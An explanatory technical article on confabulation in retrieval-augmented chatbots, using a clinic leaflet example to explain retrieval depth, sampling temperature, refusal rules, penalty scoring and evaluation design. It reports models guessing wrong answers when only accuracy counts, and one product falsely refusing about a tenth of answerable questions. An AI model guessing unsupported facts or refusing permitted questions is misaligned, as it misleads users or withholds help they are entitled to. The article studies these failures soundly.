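# Reducing confabulation in retrieval-augmented chatbots: sampling temperature, retrieval depth and refusal rules

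## How a retrieval-augmented chatbot answers, and where unsupported claims come from

A retrieval-augmented chatbot answers questions from a collection of documents. A search program finds the passages that best match the question, and a large language model uses them to write a reply. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), suits questions that the model's training cannot cover, such as those about a company's internal rules or last week's prices, and lets readers check answers against the source documents. RAG is partly meant to reduce invented answers, but the model can still write fluent sentences that the documents don't support. To limit these, the operator can adjust several settings, mainly how many passages the model receives, how randomly it chooses words, and when it must decline to answer. These settings act at different stages, and one that reduces one kind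 of error may not reduce another.

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website and gives it 300 patient leaflets to work from. A patient who is due for a gastroscopy (an examination of the stomach using a camera on a flexible tube) types, "How long before my gastroscopy do I have to stop eating?" According to the clinic's current leaflet, patients should eat nothing for six hours before the appointment and may drink water until two hours before.

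### From the question to the answer

Before the patient types anything, software splits every leaflet into passages, also called chunks, and stores each one separately. Passage length is counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. By default, the search service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide cuts passages of 800 tokens, each sharing 400 with the next, so that a sentence near a cut appears with its surrounding text in at least one passage. A cut can still separate a sentence from context it needs. If the heading "Gastroscopy" lands in one passage and "Do not eat for six hours before the test" in the next, the second passage no longer contains the name of the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives a similar example, in which a sentence about revenue growth is separated from the company's name, and proposes adding a line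 of context to each passage before storing it.

The software then indexes the passages for two kinds of search. Keyword search looks for the words in the question and gives rare words more weight. A common weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. If 12 of the clinic's 1,200 passages contain "gastroscopy", that word's weight is ln(100), or about 4.6, while "appointment", which occurs in 900, gets about 0.3. The standard ranking formula, BM25, builds on this weight. Each repetition of a word adds less to a passage's score, and the formula adjusts for length so that long passages do not rank higher just because they are long.

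Embedding search compares texts by meaning rather than by keywords. A separate model turns each passage, and later the question, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on meaning, while a sentence about eating a moon cake ranks higher on keywords but scores 28% on meaning. Embeddings are weaker on exact strings such as a drug's code number, so many systems run both keyword and embedding searches and merge the two ranked lists.

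Another model, the reranker, may then read the question together with each candidate passage and reorder the candidates. This is slow, so the reranker reads only a shortlist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives sample code for a basic system that fetches 200 candidates and keeps the best eight. The number of passages kept is the retrieval depth, k.

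The language model receives a text called the prompt, which contains the k passages, the patient's question and some instructions. The clinic's instructions might be, "Answer only from the leaflet extracts below. If they do not contain the answer, say so and give the telephone number of the ward." The second sentence is a refusal rule, and a reply that declines to answer under this rule is a refusal.

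The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) formalise this step in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Given the question x, the passages r and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, p(y | text so far, x, r). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation. Under greedy decoding, it skips the draw and always takes the most likely token. The sampling temperature is a number that reshapes the probabilities before the draw, which controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. No step in this loop checks the text against the passages. They affect the answer only by shifting the probabilities, usually a long way towards the right answer.

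Some newer chatbots do not follow this fixed order. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, contrast systems that retrieve once and then write with "agentic" ones, in which the model searches, reads the results and may search again with different words. Retrieval depth then applies to each search. In the tool described in OpenAI's *File search* guide, the model also determines whether to search at all, so it can answer without searching.

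### Two senses of confabulation

The word confabulation has a broad and a narrow sense. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the broad sense, which covers "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and output that diverges from the prompt or other input. A retrieval-augmented chatbot's input includes the retrieved passages, so in this sense a confabulation is a fluent statement that the chatbot presents as fact without support in its sources, even if the statement is true. NIST considers confabulation a natural result of how these models work, since the same process of predicting a likely next token can produce accurate and inaccurate sentences.

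Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception, and from systematic failures of reasoning.

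If twenty runs of the fasting question produce "six hours" seventeen times and "eight hours" three times, the three "eight hours" answers are confabulations in the narrow sense. Suppose patients also ask whether to stop their iron tablets before a gastroscopy. The gastroscopy leaflet does not mention iron, but the leaflet on colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, tells patients to stop it a week ahead, and the chatbot gives everyone who asks the same advice. The clinic could detect the "eight hours" answers by rerunning the question and comparing the results, which semantic entropy does quantitatively. This would not detect the unsupported iron advice, because that answer never changes.

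### Support, truth and sufficient context

Faithfulness is how well the retrieved passages support an answer. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, count a response as unfaithful if it contradicts the passages or adds something they do not contain. Faithfulness is separate from truth, so an answer can have either without the other. For example, the clinic's chatbot might add that patients should not drive for 24 hours after sedation. This is true and standard advice, but it is unfaithful if none of the retrieved passages mentions driving. The statement comes from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its training without any passages. Conversely, if the chatbot retrieves a ten-year-old leaflet that forbids food from midnight, a rule the clinic has since dropped, an answer that repeats the rule is faithful but false.

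Researchers disagree about whether truth or faithfulness to the retrieved passages matters more. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a correct statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the passages lack it, and that finding false claims is more critical. Thulke and colleagues, who work on climate questions, rank faithfulness higher because models may inevitably make mistakes on rare facts, and a reader can verify an answer that stays within its sources. The second view seems more workable for the clinic, because staff can compare an answer with the passages on the spot, whereas only a clinician can judge the advice about driving. However, a strictly faithful chatbot omits true and useful information that the leaflets lack, and repeats their mistakes.

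A formula from Fadeeva and colleagues shows how the two properties combine. For a single claim,

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

In an invented example for the clinic, a claim has a 90% chance of being faithful. Faithful claims are true 98% of the time, and unfaithful ones 60%. The probability that a claim is true is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 94%. Making every claim faithful would raise this only to 98%. The remaining 2% of claims would be false because a leaflet was wrong or the model applied a passage to the wrong question.

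Whether the chatbot should answer depends on what the passages contain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its passages as having sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in the passages. The test needs no answer key, so a program can apply it while the chatbot is running. The plausible answer can still be wrong. If the chatbot retrieves only the old leaflet, it has sufficient context for the wrong answer, "from midnight".

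The definition allows combining passages but not guessing at links between them. For example, one passage may state that sedated patients need someone to take them home. That settles whether a gastroscopy patient needs an escort only if another passage states that the clinic sedates patients for gastroscopies. Contradictory or inconclusive passages are also insufficient, as are thin sources, which are on the topic but lack the answer. The gastroscopy leaflet is a thin source when the question is about iron tablets.

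According to Joren and colleagues, the ideal chatbot answers correctly when the passages and its parametric knowledge are together sufficient, and otherwise declines or asks for more information. A clinic may want a stricter rule that excludes parametric knowledge. Under that rule, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The chatbot answers | The chatbot declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages sufficient** (when to stop eating) | Supported answer, "six hours", unless the model misreads the passage | False refusal: the patient has to telephone about something the leaflet covers |
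| **Passages insufficient** (whether to stop iron tablets) | Confabulation, even if the advice happens to be right | Correct refusal |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the chatbot answers, regardless of the quality of its answers. If retrieval returns sufficient passages for 70 of 100 questions, a chatbot that answers every question has 100% coverage and confabulates on the 30 without them. A chatbot that declines 40 questions has 60% coverage, and at least ten of its refusals are false.

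In the table, the chatbot is judged by the passages in its prompt, but a patient would judge it by the whole collection. If the collection contains the right leaflet but the search misses it, the model is correct to decline, yet the clinic's chatbot has still made a false refusal.

### Four origins of a bad claim

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of what goes wrong in these systems, drawn from three case studies. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts sixteen types of error by the stage that causes them. Someone choosing settings needs to distinguish only four origins of unsupported claims, though more than one can contribute to the same answer.

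**The needed passage is not in the prompt.** It may exist but have been split badly, missed by the search or ranked too low. If the fasting passage ranks twelfth and k is eight, raising k to fifteen adds it to the prompt. If nobody has written a leaflet on iron tablets and gastroscopy, raising k cannot help. The system then needs a refusal rule, or a separate check that the passages are sufficient before the model answers. Without either, the model tends to fill the gap from parametric knowledge or from a distractor, a passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about which stock exchange lists a certain retailer. The documents did not contain the answer, but some passages mentioned New York, and the model answered with the New York Stock Exchange.

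**The model can misread a passage that was retrieved.** The gastroscopy leaflet sets a limit of six hours for food and two for water, and a reply that allows food until two hours before has applied the water limit to food. Barnett and colleagues associate failures to extract an answer that is present with noise and contradictions in the prompt. Retrieving fewer passages may therefore reduce misreading, but it also makes it more likely that the needed passage is missing. A refusal rule offers little help because the passages contain the answer. A check that compares the finished reply with the passages can catch the error.

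**The passage itself is wrong.** An answer taken from the old leaflet has support, so it is not strictly a confabulation and will pass a faithfulness check, but it still gives the patient a false instruction. Leung and colleagues exclude errors in the documents from their classification, and none of the chatbot's settings corrects them. A higher k might retrieve the current leaflet alongside the old one and make the contradiction visible, but the reliable fix is for someone at the clinic to delete the old leaflet.

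**Sampling picks an unlikely token.** With the right passage in the prompt, the model might give "six" a probability of 92%, "eight" 5% and other numbers the rest. About one run in twelve will then get that word wrong. The risk grows with the number of facts in a reply. If ten words each carry a fact and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the reply has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. One error can also cause others, because the model calculates every later token from the text already written. After writing "eight hours", it may well tell a patient with a two o'clock appointment to finish eating by six in the morning. Lowering the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens less likely to be picked. It cannot supply a missing leaflet, and where the model's most likely token is wrong, a low temperature makes the chatbot repeat that mistake more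 often.

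## Scoring answers and refusals before changing any setting

An operator who lowers the temperature or tightens the refusal rule needs a way to tell whether the chatbot improved. Accuracy, the obvious measure, is the share of all questions that the chatbot answers correctly. A wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, so the chatbot can only gain by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to an exam without negative marking, where a student should never leave a blank.

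Suppose retrieval returns sufficient passages for 70 of the clinic's 100 test questions. One version of the chatbot answers those 70 correctly and declines the rest. Another also gets the 70 right but guesses at the remaining 30, where it gets six right and gives wrong advice on 24. The second version has the higher accuracy, 76% against 70%. Guessing never lowers the expected score, because an answer with probability p of being right adds p and a refusal adds nothing. This holds wherever the model gets its information, so, as Kalai and colleagues point out, retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds no clear answer.

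Most published tests give no credit for "I don't know". This is true of nine of the ten widely used benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) examined in one paper, and the tenth may grade "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with no documents supplied. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

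Choosing settings by accuracy can also lead an operator to switch off a check that prevents wrong answers. In another experiment in the same paper, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice, then compared its two answers and declined to answer if it judged them inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, because some of the withheld answers were right. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

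### Putting a price on wrong answers

The usual remedy is negative marking. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and a refusal earns 0. Over a whole test set,

score = (share correct) − λ × (share wrong).

The penalty weight λ is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. It also determines how confident the chatbot should be before it answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

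p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only if p − λ(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ).

Answering and declining have the same average score at the break-even confidence, λ/(1 + λ). The last three columns below give the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| λ | Break-even confidence | 60% confident | 85% confident | 95% confident |
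|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | +0.60 | +0.85 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | +0.70 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.00 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Conversely, an operator who wants answers only above a confidence t should set λ = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, λ is 3. The 2025 paper gives 2 for this case, which is an error. Some studies instead give a refusal t points and a wrong answer 0. This ranks systems in the same order, and subtracting t from each score and then dividing by 1 − t converts the scores to the scale used here.

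Choosing λ means judging how much harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong fasting time can mean a cancelled procedure or a sedated patient with a full stomach, and the clinic's staff might reasonably say that nine correct answers don't make up for it. For questions about parking, λ = 1 may be enough. If staff cannot agree on a value, they can compute the score at several values and see whether the preferred setting changes.

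A chatbot that declines every question scores zero, which makes zero a useful reference point. On the SimpleQA figures above, where the models answered without documents, an error penalty of λ = 4 gives GPT-5-mini a score of 0.160 − 4 × 0.208 = −0.67 and o4-mini a score of −2.87. At this penalty, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues want test prompts to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust its guessing as a student would. There is mixed evidence that models respond to such a sentence, which matters to an operator thinking of adding it to a chatbot's instructions. The four models in the 2026 paper declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave eleven frontier models penalties from 1 to 100 on mathematics, medical and science questions, and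 refusals stayed near zero at every penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised refusals from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% changed refusals by less than one percentage point. None of these experiments supplied retrieved passages, so they are only indirect evidence about a clinic's chatbot. Still, they are a good reason to apply the penalty afterwards, when scoring replies the chatbot has already given, because this works whether or not the model can apply the rule itself.

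### Three commercial systems compared

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) did this in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* in August 2026, with λ = 4. They tested three commercial products: OpenAI's file search with GPT-5.4, Google's File Search with Gemini 3 Flash, and CustomGPT.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used GPT-5.4 without retrieval as a baseline. They turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and set the temperature to 0 wherever the product allowed it.

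The researchers ran each product three times on the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up relative of SimpleQA. They had collected one web document per question and loaded the same 1,000 documents into every product. They found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer, and kept those 18 questions to test whether a product declines to answer when its documents lack the answer.

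| | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy when answering | Refusals | Absent-answer questions answered | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% | +0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% | +0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% | +0.767 |
| No retrieval | 28.6% | 34.0% | 16.0% | not applicable | −1.933 |

Retrieval made by far the largest difference. The baseline was wrong on more than half of all questions, while the three products were wrong on 2% to 3%. When the products answered, they were almost equally accurate, but they differed in how readily they declined. Gemini hardly ever declined. (The paper gives two refusals in 3,000 replies in one place and four in another, while a rate of 0.2% would be about six.) Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials on absent-answer questions, against 12 for OpenAI and 9 for CustomGPT.ai.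 Gemini ranks first on accuracy and OpenAI on the penalty score, although the gap between those two narrowly misses the paper's threshold for statistical significance.

Gemini's published score of 0.793 can be reproduced from the published figures. Gemini answered 96.8% of questions correctly and declined 0.2%, which leaves 3.0% wrong, so the formula gives 0.968 − 4 × 0.030 = 0.848. The difference comes from an extra rule that counts any answer to an absent-answer question as wrong, even a true one. Gemini gave 33 such true answers. Each scores −4 instead of +1, which lowers the overall score by 33 × 5 / 3,000 = 0.055, to 0.793.

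This extra rule applies to only 18 questions, but it changes the ranking. Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI leads at every penalty from 1 to 9, and that CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini somewhere between 4 and 9. If the rule is removed from their published scores, Gemini leads OpenAI by 0.938 to 0.929 at a penalty of 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai by 0.698 to 0.665 at a penalty of 9. Whether the rule is fair depends on whether answers should be judged on truth or on faithfulness to the retrieved text. On public trivia, a true answer drawn from the model's training does the user no harm. The researchers expect that answering from training will produce fabrications when the questions are about private documents the model has never seen. That seems likely, but they did not test it. An operator should decide how to count true but unsupported answers before looking at any results.

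All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the tested products. They disclose this and have released their logs, and their product did not come first on the penalty score. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to stay within the documents and gave them a set phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such a message with each request, so its product never received the refusal instruction, which the researchers discovered from the logs after the run. CustomGPT.ai's product still declined most often, while Gemini received the instruction and answered almost everything. The comparison describes three products as configured and cannot show how much of the difference is due to the models, the search or the prompts.

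### Building questions that the documents cannot answer

Do Rosario and colleagues came by their 18 questions by accident. An operator can build a larger set deliberately.

The clinic takes a question the chatbot answers well, such as the one about fasting, deletes the text that answers it and asks again. The question's wording stays the same, so it gives no clue that the answer is missing. Every copy of the answer has to be deleted. If neighbouring passages share half their text, most sentences appear in two passages, and the six-hour rule may also appear in an appointment letter. Someone should rerun the search and read the results to check for remaining copies. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) extends the method by asking the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages.

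*RefusalBench* (2025) modifies existing items instead. One of its two test sets starts from 100 questions that every frontier model in the study answered correctly, so a later failure is probably not due to the difficulty of the original question. In that set, 93.1% of the items passed human review, compared with 88.3% in the other.

The weakness of removing the leaflet is that the chatbot may still answer "six hours" from its training data, because that is a common fasting rule.

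**Test questions can use facts later than the documents.** The clinic could freeze a copy of its leaflets in March and write questions from leaflets added in April. If the model's training also ended before April, neither the frozen copy nor the training data contains the answers. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) automates this in a framework called UAEval4RAG. The framework extracts key phrases from a document collection, finds recent news on the same subjects and has a language model write a question and answer from each article. It then retrieves the closest passages from the original collection and keeps the question only if none of them answers it. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses additions to the game Minecraft in the same way. Such questions become less reliable over time, because the training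 data for next year's models may include the April leaflets.

Altering the question can also make a request unanswerable. UAEval4RAG covers six types of unanswerable request, and the news method produces only one of them. For the other five, the software picks a passage at random and has a model write a request that fits the type and explain why it fits. A second prompt checks the result. When three of the researchers reviewed 100 requests for each of two collections, 92% matched their definitions. The examples below are invented for the clinic. The percentages are the shares of replies that an automatic judge rated acceptable when Peng and colleagues ran two 2024 models on Wikipedia text with questions from TriviaQA.

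| Type | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "How long do I have to fast?" (no procedure named) | 17% | 30% |
| False presupposition | "When does the Sunday session start?" (there is none) | 81% | 94% |
| Nonsensical | "Which leaflet is heavier than Tuesday?" | 46% | 79% |
| Wrong medium | "Send me a photo of the camera." (text-only chatbot) | 32% | 88% |
| Safety concern | "How do I get sedatives I don't need?" | 58% | 76% |
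| Out of database | "Do I stop iron tablets before a gastroscopy?" | 81% | 95% |

For the underspecified question, asking which procedure the patient means is better than refusing to answer. An average over all six types, 52.5% for GPT-4o, therefore mixes several skills. The clinic should score out-of-database questions separately, because thin sources lead to confabulation on those questions.

Gemini answered nearly all of Do Rosario and colleagues' absent-answer questions, even though that category looks easy in the table. The models and prompts differ between the two studies, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain. It may be partly how close the retrieved text comes to an answer. Do Rosario and colleagues had collected each document for the question it failed to answer, which makes it a convincing distractor. An unanswerable question that retrieves only unrelated leaflets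 is a weak test, so the operator should check that the passages are at least on topic.

### Two rates, reported together

A chatbot that always declines would get a perfect score on a test made only of unanswerable questions, so the test also needs answerable questions in the same style. The results need two numbers. The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the chatbot says it lacks the answer. Thakur and colleagues do not count a premise denial as a correct abstention, such as "the clinic offers no such procedure" when the documents don't say whether it does. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the chatbot declines.

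Peng and colleagues tested three prompts with GPT-4 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With the default prompt, the system answered 49.0% of the answerable questions correctly and replied acceptably to 61.7% of the unanswerable ones. With a more restrictive prompt, these figures were 44.0% and 85.8%. The strictest prompt raised acceptable replies only slightly, to 88.0%, while correct answers fell to 16.0%. It would still have ranked first if only the unanswerable questions had been scored.

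Combining correctness and acceptable replies into one score can hide the trade-off between them. Peng and colleagues offer a joint score that weights correctness at 0.7 and acceptable replies at 0.3. On TriviaQA, the default prompt scored 77.6 and the strictest prompt 77.3. However, the default prompt produced 88.0% correct answers and 53.2% acceptable replies, while the strictest produced 74.8% and 83.0%. That difference would matter to a hospital or a museum choosing between the two chatbots.

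The counts in do Rosario and colleagues' paper allow an estimate of the false refusal rate, which the paper does not report. CustomGPT.ai declined 289 questions whose answers were in the collection, or 9.8% of them. OpenAI's rate was about 2%. Their correct abstention rates, 83% and 78%, come from too few questions to tell apart. On this evidence, CustomGPT.ai's extra caution reduced coverage considerably, with little benefit that the test could detect.

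In the logs, CustomGPT.ai's search had returned no citations for 258 of those 289 refusals, so failed retrieval probably caused most of them. A gentler refusal rule would not have supplied the missing passages. Excluding the 18 absent-answer questions, however, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's came with retrieved material attached. An operator can make the same diagnosis by storing the retrieved passages with every reply.

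Before calculating a penalty score from the two rates, the operator has to weight them by the shares of answerable and unanswerable questions in real use. Suppose setting A has a correct abstention rate of 60% and a false refusal rate of 2%, while setting B has 90% and 12%. Under both settings, 98% of the answers to answerable questions are right. At λ = 1, B scores higher if half of the test questions are unanswerable, by 0.37 to 0.27. If only a tenth of the clinic's real questions are unanswerable, A scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.75. A test set may contain more unanswerable questions than real traffic does, since they reveal confabulation, but the final score should use the real proportions. Reading a few hundred logged questions is usually enough to estimate these roughly.

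### Grading the replies

Scoring means labelling each reply as right, wrong or a refusal. The simplest method is to search for set phrases such as "I don't know", but it fails on a reply like "The leaflet does not mention iron tablets, but you should stop them a week before", which contains both a refusal phrase and a confabulation. A language model labels replies more accurately. On 240 randomly chosen replies, Moon found that a 30-billion-parameter model matched human-checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a program using phrase matching and lists of accepted answers.

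Vaguer criteria are harder to judge. Peng and colleagues labelled 150 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and labels from three judge models matched theirs on 81% to 84%. People also disagree on such questions. It helps to give the judge narrower questions, such as whether the reply states a fasting time, whether that time matches the reference answer, and whether the reply says that the information is missing. The clinic also has to decide how to score a long reply with six right facts and one wrong one. For medical instructions, it would probably count the reply as wrong.

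Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges from different companies and took the majority verdict. The three were unanimous in 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. But the judges were models, which can share a mistake, and two of them also powered products in the test. One judge ran out of quota during the run, leaving 815 gradings to the other two. When the researchers added the missing votes, 12 grades changed, ten of them in favour of their own product, so the remaining disagreements were not random. Trial runs had also exposed a fault in the program that separates refusals from answers, which would have recorded every refusal as a wrong answer. Reading twenty refusals by hand would catch such a fault, which would otherwise make any stricter refusal rule appear to produce many more wrong answers.

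Even a good judge overstates the error rate when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and the judge catches 97% of these but also marks 3% of the right answers as wrong. The measured error rate is 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%, and about six in ten of the reported errors are actually right answers. A person should therefore read every answer the judge marks as wrong, and a random sample of those it passes.

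### How many questions are enough

If the clinic checks 100 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If the rate is r and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher rate, the check would find at least one error more than 95% of the time. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, the clinic needs about 300 answers with no errors. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

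Here n counts only answers, not refusals. A chatbot with 60% coverage gives 60 answers to 100 questions, so finding no confabulations is still consistent with a true rate of up to 5%. A stricter refusal rule leaves fewer answers, which makes a low confabulation rate harder to establish unless the test set grows.

Repeating a question adds little information, because a chatbot that handles it badly once will usually do so again. In Do Rosario and colleagues' data, only 1% to 3% of outcomes changed between runs. Their 54 trials on absent-answer questions are therefore closer to 18 independent observations, and the published margins of error are too narrow because they treat every trial as independent. CustomGPT.ai answered about 3 of the 18, which is compatible with a true rate of 6% to 39%. Gemini answered practically all of them, which puts its true rate above roughly 83% by the 3/n rule,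 so the two products still differ clearly after this correction.

Comparing two settings takes fewer questions if both are tested on the same ones. The operator can then look only at the questions whose outcomes changed. If 12 changed, ten for the better and two for the worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. For a split of nine to three, the figure is about 15%, which is too high for the result to be convincing. It helps to run the unchanged chatbot twice first, to see how many outcomes change on their own. If the clinic tries ten settings on one set of questions and keeps the best, part of the best setting's lead is luck, so the final figures should come from questions that weren't used to choose it.

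## Setting the sampling temperature

Once an operator can score the chatbot's replies, temperature is the easiest setting to try, because it is a single number sent with each request. Experiments with supplied documents find little overall difference between a temperature of zero and a temperature of one, although the usual advice for factual work is to set it to zero.

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The program then turns the scores into probabilities:

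pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the sampling probabilities are the model's own. For two tokens with logits z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first against the second are exp((z₁ − z₂)/T), so halving T squares the odds. Suppose the model gives "six" a probability of 92%, "eight" 5% and one other number 3%. At T = 0.5, squaring each figure and rescaling gives "six" 99.6% and "eight" 0.3%. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Since dividing by zero is undefined, programs treat T = 0 as greedy decoding and take the most probable token.

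### Slips and systematic errors

The clinic's chatbot gets two questions, one about the fasting time and one about iron tablets. For the fasting time, the supported token, "six", leads its only rival, "eight", by 2. For the iron tablets, the reply can open with "Stop", which begins the unsupported advice, or "The", which begins "The leaflets do not mention iron tablets". Here "Stop" leads by 0.5.

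| Temperature | Chance of "eight" (supported token leads by 2) | Chance of "Stop" (unsupported token leads by 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 11.9% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 5.4% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 73% |
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates the wrong fasting time, but it makes the wrong iron advice more frequent, until every patient who asks receives it. A lower temperature also makes the iron error harder to notice. If a staff member asks about iron tablets five times at T = 1, there is a 91% chance that at least one reply will be a refusal, which would show that something is wrong. At T = 0.2, the chance is 33%.

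For this reason, checks that compare several answers to the same question, such as semantic entropy, need a temperature above zero. But *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher values made answers more varied without consistently improving hallucination detection, because some of the added variety was unrelated to errors.

A two-token example is too small to show what happens at temperatures well above 1. A real vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, nearly all of which would make no sense at any given point. If the right token's logit is 15 higher than each of theirs, their combined probability is 3% at T = 1. At T = 2 it is 98%, and the reply becomes gibberish.

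A long answer gains more from a low temperature than a one-word answer does, because each fact it states is another chance for a slip. Suppose a reply about preparing for a procedure states 30 facts, and for each one the supported token's logit is 4 higher than that of its only rival. At T = 1, the chance of a slip on any one fact is 1.8%. The chance of at least one slip in the reply is 42% at T = 1, 9% at T = 0.7 and 1% at T = 0.5.

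If the model instead prefers the unsupported token, by 0.5, for just one of those 30 facts, the chance of at least one error is 78% at T = 1, 70% at T = 0.7, 73% at T = 0.5 and 92% at T = 0.2. The best temperature is now an intermediate one, and it depends on how many of the errors are slips. That number differs between models and document collections, so there is no reason to expect one temperature to suit every chatbot.

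### Experiments with supplied documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest test. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, ran 35 open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times each. Each prompt contained 32,000 to 200,000 tokens of documents, which a program had written by filling templates from a database. The database held every correct answer, so a program could also score the models' answers without a judge model. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or details that a particular document left out. Roig calls an invented answer to one of these questions a fabrication, which corresponds closely to a confabulation from thin sources.

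Roig compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them. It gave the least fabrication in 42, while one of the higher temperatures did so in the other 48. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. But the 48 combines the results of three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would have the least fabrication about a quarter of the time, and it did 47% of the time. On these figures, zero is still the best single guess, but it doesn't guarantee the least fabrication.

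The differences were also small. With 32,000-token prompts, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Choosing the temperature only to reduce fabrication would also help little. In Roig's tables, switching from a model's most accurate configuration to the one with the least fabrication lowered the fabrication rate by about 0.2 points for the median model. The largest reduction was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which still fabricated 49.5% of the time. Even these reductions may come partly from hardware, which Roig also varied.

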